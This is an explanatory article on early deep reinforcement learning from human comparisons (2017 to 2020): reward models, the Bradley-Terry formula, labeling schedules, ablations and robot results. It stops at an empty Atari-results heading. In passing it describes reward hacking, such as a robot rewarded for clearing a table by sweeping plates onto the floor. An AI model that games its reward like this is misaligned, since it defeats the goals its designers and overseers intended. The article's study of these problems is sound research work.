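# Early deep reinforcement learning from sparse human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

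## Background: why human judgment was too scarce to serve as the reward

Reinforcement learning from human comparisons trains an artificial agent on a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. A person picks the better of two samples of the agent's behavior. A neural network learns to predict such choices, and its predictions serve as the score that the agent learns to raise. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to large neural networks between 2017 and 2020, first with simulated robots and Atari games and then with text. Later versions, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of training chatbots.

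The second network is needed because reinforcement learning requires too many scores for people to provide them all. People who can judge behavior could otherwise, in principle, score the agent themselves.

### How reinforcement learning uses reward

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step *t* it receives an observation, such as the last few frames of a video game or the joint angles of a robot, and it returns an action, such as a joystick movement or a set of forces on the joints. The environment then supplies a number, the reward *r*<sub>t</sub>. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy; in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. One run from a starting state to an end, for instance a game from the first life to the last, is an episode. Training looks for a policy with a high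 expected value of

*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

The training algorithm tries actions, makes those that preceded high reward more likely, and repeats this a very large number of times. It relies on reward because nobody tells the agent which action was right. In an Atari game, the repetition is easy because the game's program computes the points.

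If a person had to supply the points instead, they would have to watch the whole training run, which for Atari agents of the period was ordinarily about 50 million steps. The console draws 60 frames a second and these agents choose an action on every fourth frame, so the run contains about 926 hours of play. Watching it at normal speed for eight hours a day would take nearly four months. The computer needs about a day, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the study that opened this line of work. Judging every step separately would take a person some 20 working years at three seconds per step, which is about as fast as that study's contractors compared two short clips. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback could not serve directly as the reward, and that the amount required had to fall by several orders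 of magnitude.

People also cannot score a learning algorithm's outputs once and reuse the scores throughout training. Paul Christiano had explained why in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital. The algorithm's outputs change as it learns, so people have to keep supplying new judgments. A game-playing agent, for example, reaches new screens as it improves. Christiano regarded the amount of human feedback required as a constraint on which techniques anyone could practically pursue, and as an especially hard one for keeping AI systems under control. By 2016 AI safety researchers called the general problem scalable oversight. It covers cases in which the designer can evaluate behavior, perhaps by asking a person, but cannot practically do so often, and the system may then extrapolate badly from the few evaluations it gets.

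### Writing the reward by hand, or demonstrating the task

The usual way to avoid asking a person at every step is to write a reward function, a formula that computes the score from the agent's sensor readings. This sometimes works. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an example in which a simulated one-legged robot had to do a backflip. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that starts at 1 and grows with height (weight 0.3), effort in the joints (0.1) and backward movement (0.05). It took two hours to write, and the robot did flip, though less elegantly than one trained on under an hour of human comparisons. The three weights don't follow from the definition of a backflip, so someone had to find values that worked.

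For other tasks, such as Christiano and colleagues' examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, it is unclear what the formula should contain. A designer might reward a robot for every object that its camera no longer sees on the table, but the robot would then get the same reward for sweeping the plates onto the floor. Getting a high reward without achieving the intended result is known as reward hacking. In medicine, the difficulty is that a numerical reward needs a value for a patient's death, an example that *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) takes from earlier work on preference learning. Any value is fairly arbitrary, and designers can learn how it affects the resulting policy only by trial and error.

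The other established approach is to learn from demonstrations. A person performs the task, and the agent either copies the recorded actions (behavioral cloning) or infers a reward function that would explain them and then trains on it (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods need someone who can perform the task through the agent's controls. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that many robots have more moving parts than a simple interface can control, and that piloting even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. In swarm robotics, where many small robots act together, the desired behavior is defined for the swarm as a whole, and usually nobody knows what any single robot should do.

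Where a good demonstration exists, it carries a lot of information. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) compared inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory, with a learner that received only rankings. The learner with the demonstration found the best policy in its second round on a simulated cancer treatment and in its seventh on mountain car, a standard test problem. The learner with rankings took about 15 rounds to catch up on each. The case for using judgments therefore rests on tasks that people cannot do but can recognize when done well, and later evidence suggests that such tasks exist. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes a 2018 experiment by Warnell and colleagues in which agents trained on human feedback eventually outperformed their trainers.

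### Learning from judgments before 2017

The idea of replacing a person with a model of their judgments was already several years old. Knox and Stone used it in a system called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval or another for disapproval. The system fits a function that predicts the trainer's response to any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval, even after the trainer stops pressing keys.

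TAMER worked with real people. Nine trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. The script for the Tetris sessions, posted on Knox and Stone's (2009) *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for training. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, which was faster progress than any earlier method had made. But the best automatic methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

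Two design choices explain both how quickly the agent learned and why its performance was limited. First, the predictor was linear, a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen, so a few minutes of key presses were enough to fit it. Second, the agent pursued only immediate approval. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't have to work out which past action earned a later reward. That holds only while the trainer can foresee those consequences. In mountain car, the agent acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the system had to spread the credit for each key press over the steps from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

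*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) replaced approval with ranking. A robot carried out a complete run, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The method described each run by a vector **u**, the fraction of time the robot had spent in each of several hundred recurring combinations of sensor and motor values. It estimated the run's worth as the weighted sum ⟨**w**, **u**⟩, with the weights **w** learned from the rankings. Between rankings, the robot searched for a policy with a high estimated worth plus a bonus for novelty, and demonstrated that policy next. In a maze, with runs of 2,000 steps, the method reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's verdicts directly, without the learned estimate. This comparison is the clearest evidence among the precursors that a learned estimate can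 reduce the number of human judgments needed.

The expert in the maze, however, was a program that preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it earlier. The 2012 system, APRIL, chose each demonstration by how much the expert's answer was expected to improve the best policy so far, and it also took its rankings from a program. Akrour and colleagues reasonably cited reproducibility, but a program does not tire or misread a long run. Their 2014 system partly allowed for human error by assuming that users err more often when two runs are close in quality, and by estimating how reliable the user was. In simulation, a learner that underestimated the user's competence presented less informative pairs, and the simulated user then made more mistakes. The 2014 tests covered a grid of 25 positions, a pole balanced on a cart, a bicycle, and a small humanoid robot that learned to reach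 a target posture such as a raised hand. The pole took two rounds of feedback on average and the bicycle about 15, while the grid took 30. Akrour and colleagues attributed the grid's result to a description of behavior that ignored which positions were adjacent.

These systems' features were the obstacle to larger tasks. For the pole, they were nine preset regions of the state space. For the 2011 robots and for APRIL, they came from automatic clustering of the robot's own logs, so when Christiano and colleagues describe the features in the 2012 and 2014 systems as hand-coded, this is about right only for the pole. As the 2011 paper acknowledged, the number of clusters grows exponentially with their fineness and with the number of independent dimensions in the data. Clustering was manageable with eight infrared sensors and two motors, but an Atari screen has more than 30,000 pixels.

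Ranking complete runs also doesn't show which part of a run decided the expert's verdict, since a long run may contain both a good stretch and a bad one. The French group suspected that experts often react to fragments. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) had the expert compare two short clips, mostly ten to twenty steps long, that began from the same state. The learner kept a probability distribution over policies the expert might have in mind and chose pairs of clips whose comparison would change that distribution most. On mountain car, 50 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 500 chosen at random, though on two of the four test problems the choice of pairs made little difference.

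The deep learning work kept the short clip, but the rest of the design suited small problems. Wilson and colleagues needed a simulator that they could restart from any chosen state, and some knowledge of which starting states were worth asking about. In the bicycle task, they had to start clips only from nearly balanced positions, because from most others no policy can prevent a fall and all policies look alike. The states had two to four dimensions, the policies used features supplied in advance, and the expert was again a program, which compared each clip with the target policy.

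### Letting a model answer for the person

The 2017 study scaled these systems up. People compare short clips of the agent's behavior, and a neural network called the reward model learns from their answers to assign a score to any moment of behavior, using a formula given in the next section. The reward model then scores every step of training, much faster than people could, and the agent learns from those scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. As the agent changes, people compare clips of its latest behavior, and the reward model learns from those comparisons too. A few thousand comparisons can supply millions of rewards, provided that the model's scores for behavior no person has seen roughly match human judgment. Where they don't, the agent learns behavior that the model wrongly rewards.

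The reward model is a deep network that works from raw observations, so it needs no list of features, but it does need more answers than the fifteen or thirty that had sufficed for a linear formula. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour experiments but used less than ten times as much human time, because a clip of one or two seconds takes far less time to watch than a complete run. The human time attributed to the Akrour experiments is mostly hypothetical, since programs did most of the ranking. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a research agenda based on the same two steps of learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent on it.

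Three studies closely followed the first. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recorded human play. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summaries. In the two game studies, the first and the 2018 one, a program answered many of the comparisons in place of a person.

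| Study | Year | Task | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks; seven Atari games | 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game from people |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 2018 | Nine Atari games | Up to 6,800 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Continuing a text in a given style; summarizing news articles and Reddit posts | About 5,000 per style; about 60,000 per summarization dataset |
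| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summarizing Reddit posts | About 65,000 |

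## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model to them

During training in the 2017 study, three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for one another: the agent learned from the reward model's scores, people compared clips of the agent's behavior, and a program fitted the reward model to their answers. The reward therefore kept changing as the agent learned, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that could tolerate a changing reward.

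In the 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues carried out the same stages one after another. Their runs had 500 rounds of 100,000 agent steps each, and the reward model stayed fixed within a round. When people did the labeling, new labels arrived about every six hours, or once every twelve rounds.

### The question and the instructions

Each query showed the labeler two clips, which lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds in Atari (25 steps). The labeler pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". The software stored a choice of the left clip as the weights (1, 0), the right clip as (0, 1) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5). It discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

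The two clips usually began in different situations, unlike those in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. One might come from an advanced level of a game and the other from its opening seconds, so a labeler could be unsure whether to pick the clip with the better play or the one with the better position.

Under the written instructions, contractors were to judge the play shown in each clip, not extra lives or a higher level. They were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play, but if they saw it die, the clip was definitely bad. The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes first, because it is hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

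Each task also had its own rules. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the center of the body should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to keep its tip near a target, staying a middling distance away throughout was better than being near for part of the time and far away for the rest. Rules this specific nearly put the hidden reward function into words. The benchmark experiments therefore tested whether an agent could learn a known goal from comparisons alone, and they are weaker evidence about goals that nobody has yet put into words.

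Christiano and colleagues also removed other sources of information about the goal. They blanked out the score in all seven Atari games, as well as the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. In the robot tasks, they dropped the usual penalty on large joint forces because people can't see forces in a video.

### The labeling schedule

Labeling began before the agent started learning. In the robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, as did 500 of the 5,500 in each Atari game. In Atari, the reward model also trained for 200 passes on these first labels before the policy started to learn, because the agent might otherwise have settled irreversibly into bad behavior under an untrained reward model.

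After that the rate of labeling fell. In the robot tasks it was proportional to 2,000,000/(*T* + 2,000,000), where *T* is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after two million frames. The Atari tasks used five million instead of two million. The schedule is a compromise, because early labels make the reward model usable from the start, but only later labels can cover behavior the agent didn't show at first. In the version Ibarz and colleagues used, roughly half of the 6,300 labels collected after the initial 500 arrive in the first 12 million of 50 million steps.

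Labelers followed the schedule only approximately. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor deviated from it, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that labeling in bursts concentrated too many labels in narrow parts of some Atari games. For Atari, they fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would carry enough weight.

### From answers to a score for every step

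For the robots the reward model was a small network, with two layers of 64 units, that received the agent's observation and action at each step. For Atari it was a convolutional network, a type suited to images, and it received the last four frames. Nobody labels the score of a single step. To connect it with the labelers' choices, Christiano and colleagues added up the scores over all the steps of a clip. Call the two totals *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is

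*P* = exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>B</sub>)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise choices. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings is similarly used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

If clip A totals 2.0 and clip B totals 1.0, then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(1.0) is 2.72, and *P* is 7.39/10.11, or 0.731. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same *P*.

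Fitting means changing the network's weights until such predictions agree with the stored answers as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ<sub>A</sub> ln *P* + μ<sub>B</sub> ln(1 − *P*)]

where μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are the stored weights. In the example the loss is 0.313 if the labeler chose A, 1.313 if the labeler chose B, and 0.813 for a tie. A tie costs least when both totals are equal, so ties also carry information.

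The formula uses only the sum of the step scores in each clip, so one answer pushes the score of every step in clip A by the same amount. The push is larger when the answer is unexpected. It is 0.731 downward if the labeler chose B and 0.269 upward if the labeler chose A. It therefore takes many comparisons to show which moments decided the labelers' choices. Frames of an exploding enemy ship appear mostly in clips that people preferred, while frames of empty space appear in both preferred and rejected clips, so the network fits the answers best by giving the explosion the higher score.

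In the original formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks toward zero as the gap between the clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore changed the formula to assume that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers favor each clip, so the prediction becomes 0.9*P* + 0.05. In the example, it falls from 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. Even when *P* is 1, the prediction is only 0.95.

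This ceiling limits the damage from mistakes. If the totals differ by 10 and the labeler picks the worse clip, the plain formula gives a loss of 10.0, and the network would distort many other scores to reduce it. With the adjustment, the loss is 3.0. The assumed rate implies that people get a clear-cut pair wrong 5% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues, who kept the same formula, observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their labelers, so the assumption was realistic, if slightly optimistic.

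They also checked how closely the reward model fitted its labels. No model can bring the loss on a tie below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so the share of ties in the data determines the minimum average loss. In Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss came fairly close to that minimum. In Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest it was 50% to 100% above it, and in Enduro more than four times as high. Enduro's score rises continuously with the speed of the car, so the synthetic oracle, the program that answered in place of a person, often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The reward model didn't capture these differences but did capture crashes, and the agent learned to play well, so a high loss on the comparisons doesn't by itself show that the learned reward is unusable.

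### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 0.1 to the score of every step raises the total of each 25-step clip by 2.5. The difference between any two totals stays the same, and so do the predicted preferences. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine whether an ordinary step should score slightly above or slightly below zero.

If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not affect which policy is best. If the agent can influence when an episode ends, the constant can make the opposite behavior optimal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to reach the goal quickly. If each step earns a point instead, the best policy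 is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of equal-length clips come out the same in both cases. In their grid experiments with episodes of varying length, a reward fitted in the standard way performed very badly unless they added a correction.

The comparisons leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined, so Christiano and colleagues fixed it by convention, shifting the reward model's output to a mean of zero. They also removed episode endings because, they said, endings leak information about the task. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls, the agent can learn something about falling without any human feedback. They instead gave a robot that fell a penalty and let the episode continue, and they gave Atari agents no signal when they lost a life or the game restarted. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant is another reason researchers in this field so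 often use fixed-length episodes.

With the endings removed, the agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained never learned to surface in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for air. The penalty for the end of a game was small, and staying under water gave the agents more time to shoot enemies.

The reward scale that best fits the comparisons depends on how consistently people choose the clip with the higher total. Doubling every score in the worked example raises *P* from 0.731 to 0.881. The scale doesn't change which policy is best, but reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards they receive. Christiano and colleagues therefore set the standard deviation of the reward model's output to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

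Differences in magnitude are harder to recover. Ibarz and colleagues note that comparing a reward of 10 with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if its training data happens to include pairs that connect the two cases through rewards in between. In their Seaquest example, the comparisons did not capture how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies.

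An example from Knox and colleagues shows why the best action can depend on the size of the rewards, not just their order. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, so it earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the win is worth only 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. A labeler who always prefers the clip with the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both versions, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model can distinguish them only if labelers sometimes choose the worse clip, and do so less often when the gap in reward is wide. The synthetic oracle, which supplied the labels for many of the experiments, never made such mistakes.

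One remedy is to ask how strongly the labeler prefers a clip. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) replaced the three possible answers with any number between 0 and 1, and obtained higher rewards in simulated robot tasks. However, a program supplied the numbers. It calculated the strength of a preference by comparing the winning clip with clips in general, not with the losing clip, so a narrow win by an excellent clip counted as a strong preference. The result suggests that graded answers can provide useful extra information, but it doesn't show that people could supply it.

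### Several reward models, and the choice of clips

A neural network trained on a few thousand labels can memorize them and still score new behavior badly. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement so that some appeared more than once. They normalized the three outputs and used the average as the reward.

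For each reward model, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" held out a fraction 1/*e* of the data, about 37%, to check for memorizing. A loss much higher on the held-out data than on the training data is a sign of it. To limit memorizing, the paper used an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and adjusted its strength to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks it also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

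The ensemble also determined which pairs of clips the labelers compared. The software collected ten times as many candidate pairs as the labelers would see, had each of the three models predict the winner, and sent the labelers the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The idea is that an answer adds little information when all the models already predict it. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives the measure as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of models that predict a win for the first clip. With three models this can only be 0, when they agree, or 0.22, when they split two to one. If this was the measure used, the method could identify the pairs on which the models disagreed but couldn't rank them. Christiano and colleagues called the method "a crude approximation" and would ideally have estimated how useful each answer would be.

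### Removing the parts one at a time

To find out which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments, changing or removing one part at a time. The synthetic oracle answered all the queries, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for most of the Atari runs. They averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari.

Choosing queries by disagreement was the most doubtful part of the method, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried it a year later and found that it was no better than random choice and slowed updates of the reward model, so they used a single network and random pairs instead.

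Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested several ways of selecting comparisons between summaries, including ensemble disagreement, and none did significantly better than random selection. One suggested reason why simple uncertainty is a poor guide is that a prediction can be uncertain because people would disagree about the pair too, in which case another label adds little information. An ensemble is supposed to distinguish this from uncertainty caused by too little data, but it didn't help here either.

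By contrast, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random in every setting tested on a simulated running robot. The advantage was largest when the ensemble started from 50 labeled pairs, probably because 25 were too few to produce meaningful disagreement and 100 were enough to train a good reward model without any selection.

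The largest reported gain comes from language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a method that chose its queries by estimated uncertainty needed fewer than 20,000 human choices to match a standard method trained on 200,000. It is unclear how much of this tenfold saving came from better queries, because the two methods differed in other ways. The new method also added a small positive nudge to each training signal and used a more elaborate network to estimate uncertainty, while the standard method worked from a fixed set of labels. Together, these results suggest that choosing queries well can save labels, but that the three-model version of 2017 was probably too crude to do it reliably.

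The ablations provide less evidence about the ensemble and the regularization. Choosing queries by disagreement requires more than one reward model, so the runs without an ensemble also used random queries, and any difference could come from either change. In another set of runs, Christiano and colleagues removed the L2 penalty and kept dropout. They wrote that both the ensemble and the regularization had helped in early experiments, but they drew no separate conclusion about either when discussing the ablations.

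In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. They didn't run this test in Atari, where the reward model always needed several consecutive frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, whereas for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to the length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip in that proportional range.

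In the last of these tests, the oracle gave each clip a score, its true total reward, instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that score. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information. This is probably because the size of the reward varied greatly in those tasks, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison requires only the order. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The test was favorable to scores because the oracle's scores were always consistent, whereas Christiano and colleagues had found that people are far more consistent when they compare than when they give absolute scores.

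### Whether people choose by adding up reward

All of this assumes that a person prefers the clip in which more reward accumulates. That seems wrong in some simple cases. In the grid where the agent loses a point at every step, one clip might show the agent walking toward the goal and another show it walking away. The totals are equal, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split, but most people would presumably choose the clip in which the agent is getting closer.

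Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret instead. The regret of a step is the expected return from acting perfectly from that point on, minus the expected return after the action the agent took. Regret is zero for a perfect action and positive for any other. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and people tend to prefer the clip with less regret. Their formula keeps the form of the Bradley-Terry model but replaces total reward with negative regret.

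Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions on a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost one or two for each step, depending on the road surface. Workers recruited online learned these values, drove the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Because they knew the true reward, they could calculate what each formula predicted for every pair.

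| Assumption about how people choose | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 |
| By summed reward | 0.62 |
| By regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, though neither formula predicted them very well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of about 57% for the actual answer, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing.

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers. With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward formula. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward formula. Without that part, it did worse than driving at random.

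Regret is also much harder to use. Calculating it requires the value of optimal behavior under the current reward model, which changes whenever the model does. Knox and colleagues could approximate regret on a small grid, but doing so in an Atari game would mean estimating the solution to a new reinforcement learning problem at each update.

The simpler formula may still work even if people judge by regret, a question that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. If people's answers depend on summed regret but the software fits them as summed reward, the best-fitting score for each step is its negative regret. An agent that maximizes this score picks an action with zero regret at every step, which is the right behavior. The error would then be harmless, and the agent would get useful feedback immediately instead of waiting for a distant reward.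 But the constant is still undetermined, so if the fitted scores are slightly too high and episodes can end, the agent may again gain by staying away from the goal.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes another alternative, in which people judge a clip by adding its reward to the value they expect from the situation in which it ends. Such a labeler would credit an agent for a reckless move that happens to leave it in a good position, whereas a labeler who judges by regret would still mark the move down.

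The instructions given to labelers may affect which of these descriptions fits. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a car, one in which it speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and another in which it escapes a crash with a scrape. The escape is better by regret, but the speeding car is better by summed reward because nothing bad has happened to it yet. A contractor who followed the 2017 rule about judging only visible events would also have to choose the speeding car, so the rule pushed people toward the behavior that the formula assumed.

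Experiments provide evidence that such a push can work. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again and taught some people to compare paths by summed reward and others by regret. Each group's answers then fitted the formula it had learned more closely than untrained people's answers did. When the test used a different game, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret didn't, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some formulas in some settings.

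Answers that agreed better with the formula didn't always produce a better reward function, though. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the summed-reward formula to fit answers from people trained to use summed reward, the resulting driving was comparatively poor. Instructions also don't fully control how people choose. The contractors in Ibarz and colleagues' study had the same rule about visible outcomes but still favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't. The summed-reward formula is best understood as an approximation that the instructions made more accurate.

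### Whether one scale fits every pair

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each item has a single score and that the odds between any two items depend only on their scores, however similar the items are. This assumption applies to text as well. Psychologists and economists have long argued that it fails for near-copies. When two options are almost the same, people compare them on the few details that differ and choose the better one more consistently than the scores imply.

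Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots. They measured it with a multiplier *k* on the difference between the chatbots' scores. For two versions of the same chatbot, *k* was 1.37, relative to 1 for unrelated chatbots. If the same thing happened when comparing two samples from one policy, which are also closely related, the reward model would misjudge how much better one sample is than the other. These are the comparisons that matter most for training. But the result may not carry over, because an Arena score describes a chatbot's average over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

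Bakshi and colleagues tested the idea on reward-model data by reanalyzing the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released with their 2020 study. They used about 177,000 comparisons, including many that the original team collected for evaluation. For two summaries from the same policy, they estimated *k* at 1.17, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 1.24. In the worked example above, this value would raise the probability from 0.731 to 0.763.

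Bakshi and colleagues' own checks cast doubt on the estimate. *k* was 1.02 in the training portion alone and 1.08 in the evaluation portion, and both intervals included 1. Summaries with more similar meanings had lower values of *k*, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When they ran the analysis on simulated answers with a known *k*, the errors were about half as large as the effect they were looking for. They consider the test inconclusive for summaries from the same policy.

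## Training simulated robots and Atari players on the learned reward

Most of the 2017 experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid this function from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons, and then used the function to measure how well it did. For each task they trained separate agents on labels from people, on labels from the synthetic oracle, and on the true reward. They aimed only to come close to the agents trained on the true reward, because the comparisons gave the agent much less information about the goal.

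### Tasks, algorithms and precautions

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Hopper (one leg), Walker (two legs), Ant (four legs), Cheetah and Swimmer, a body has to move or stay up. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its tip to a target, and in Pendulum and Double Pendulum, a cart has to keep one or two poles upright. Pendulum was included for comparison because it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier studies. The true rewards were simple formulas, most of them weighted sums of positions, distances and velocities, and none went beyond squared terms. A much simpler reward model would therefore have been enough for these tasks. The Atari games were a harder test of the neural network.

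The robots learned with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The Atari agents learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which estimates how much reward to expect in a situation and makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the estimate. Both algorithms learn from experience the current policy has just produced and then discard that experience, so the agent never learns from rewards that the reward model has since revised.

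Christiano and colleagues changed only one of the standard settings, TRPO's entropy bonus, which is a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions partly random. Without this bonus, a robot that has settled on one way of moving may never try the behavior that an updated reward model scores highly.

The task changes described in the previous section kept the agent from learning the goal without the comparisons. If the score had been visible, the reward model could have learned to read the points off the screen instead of learning which events earn them. BeamRider's ship counter and Enduro's speedometer would have given similar hints. Visible episode endings could have taught the agent to avoid dying, even without labels. In every game except Pong, the oracle's comparisons instead reflected a penalty for the end of an episode, and the agent had to learn the penalty from them.

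### Results on the robot tasks

On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable and varied more from run to run. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on 350 and 1,400 synthetic labels. With 1,400, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward could work better than the true reward because it was better shaped. Reward shaping means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal, so that it doesn't have to reach the goal by chance before it gets any reward. The reward model assigns positive scores to whatever usually comes before high reward, because such moments often appear in the clips that win comparisons. A robot might then get credit for a posture from which it can run, as well as for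 running. The published version of the paper adds that small changes in the relative size of the rewards, or the entropy bonus, might also explain the difference. No reported experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

Labels from people were usually only slightly less useful than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, so 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. This estimate is rough because the results for synthetic labels and for the true reward are averages of five runs, while each result for human labels comes from a single run. Contractors who didn't know the method labeled six of the eight tasks, and one author labeled the other two, Reacher and Cheetah, for lack of time.

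On Ant, human labels clearly worked better than synthetic ones. The researchers told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. Ant's true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning. The labelers therefore shaped the reward well, but the idea came from the researchers. A designer with the same idea could have tried a larger bonus in the reward formula.

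### Results on the seven Atari games

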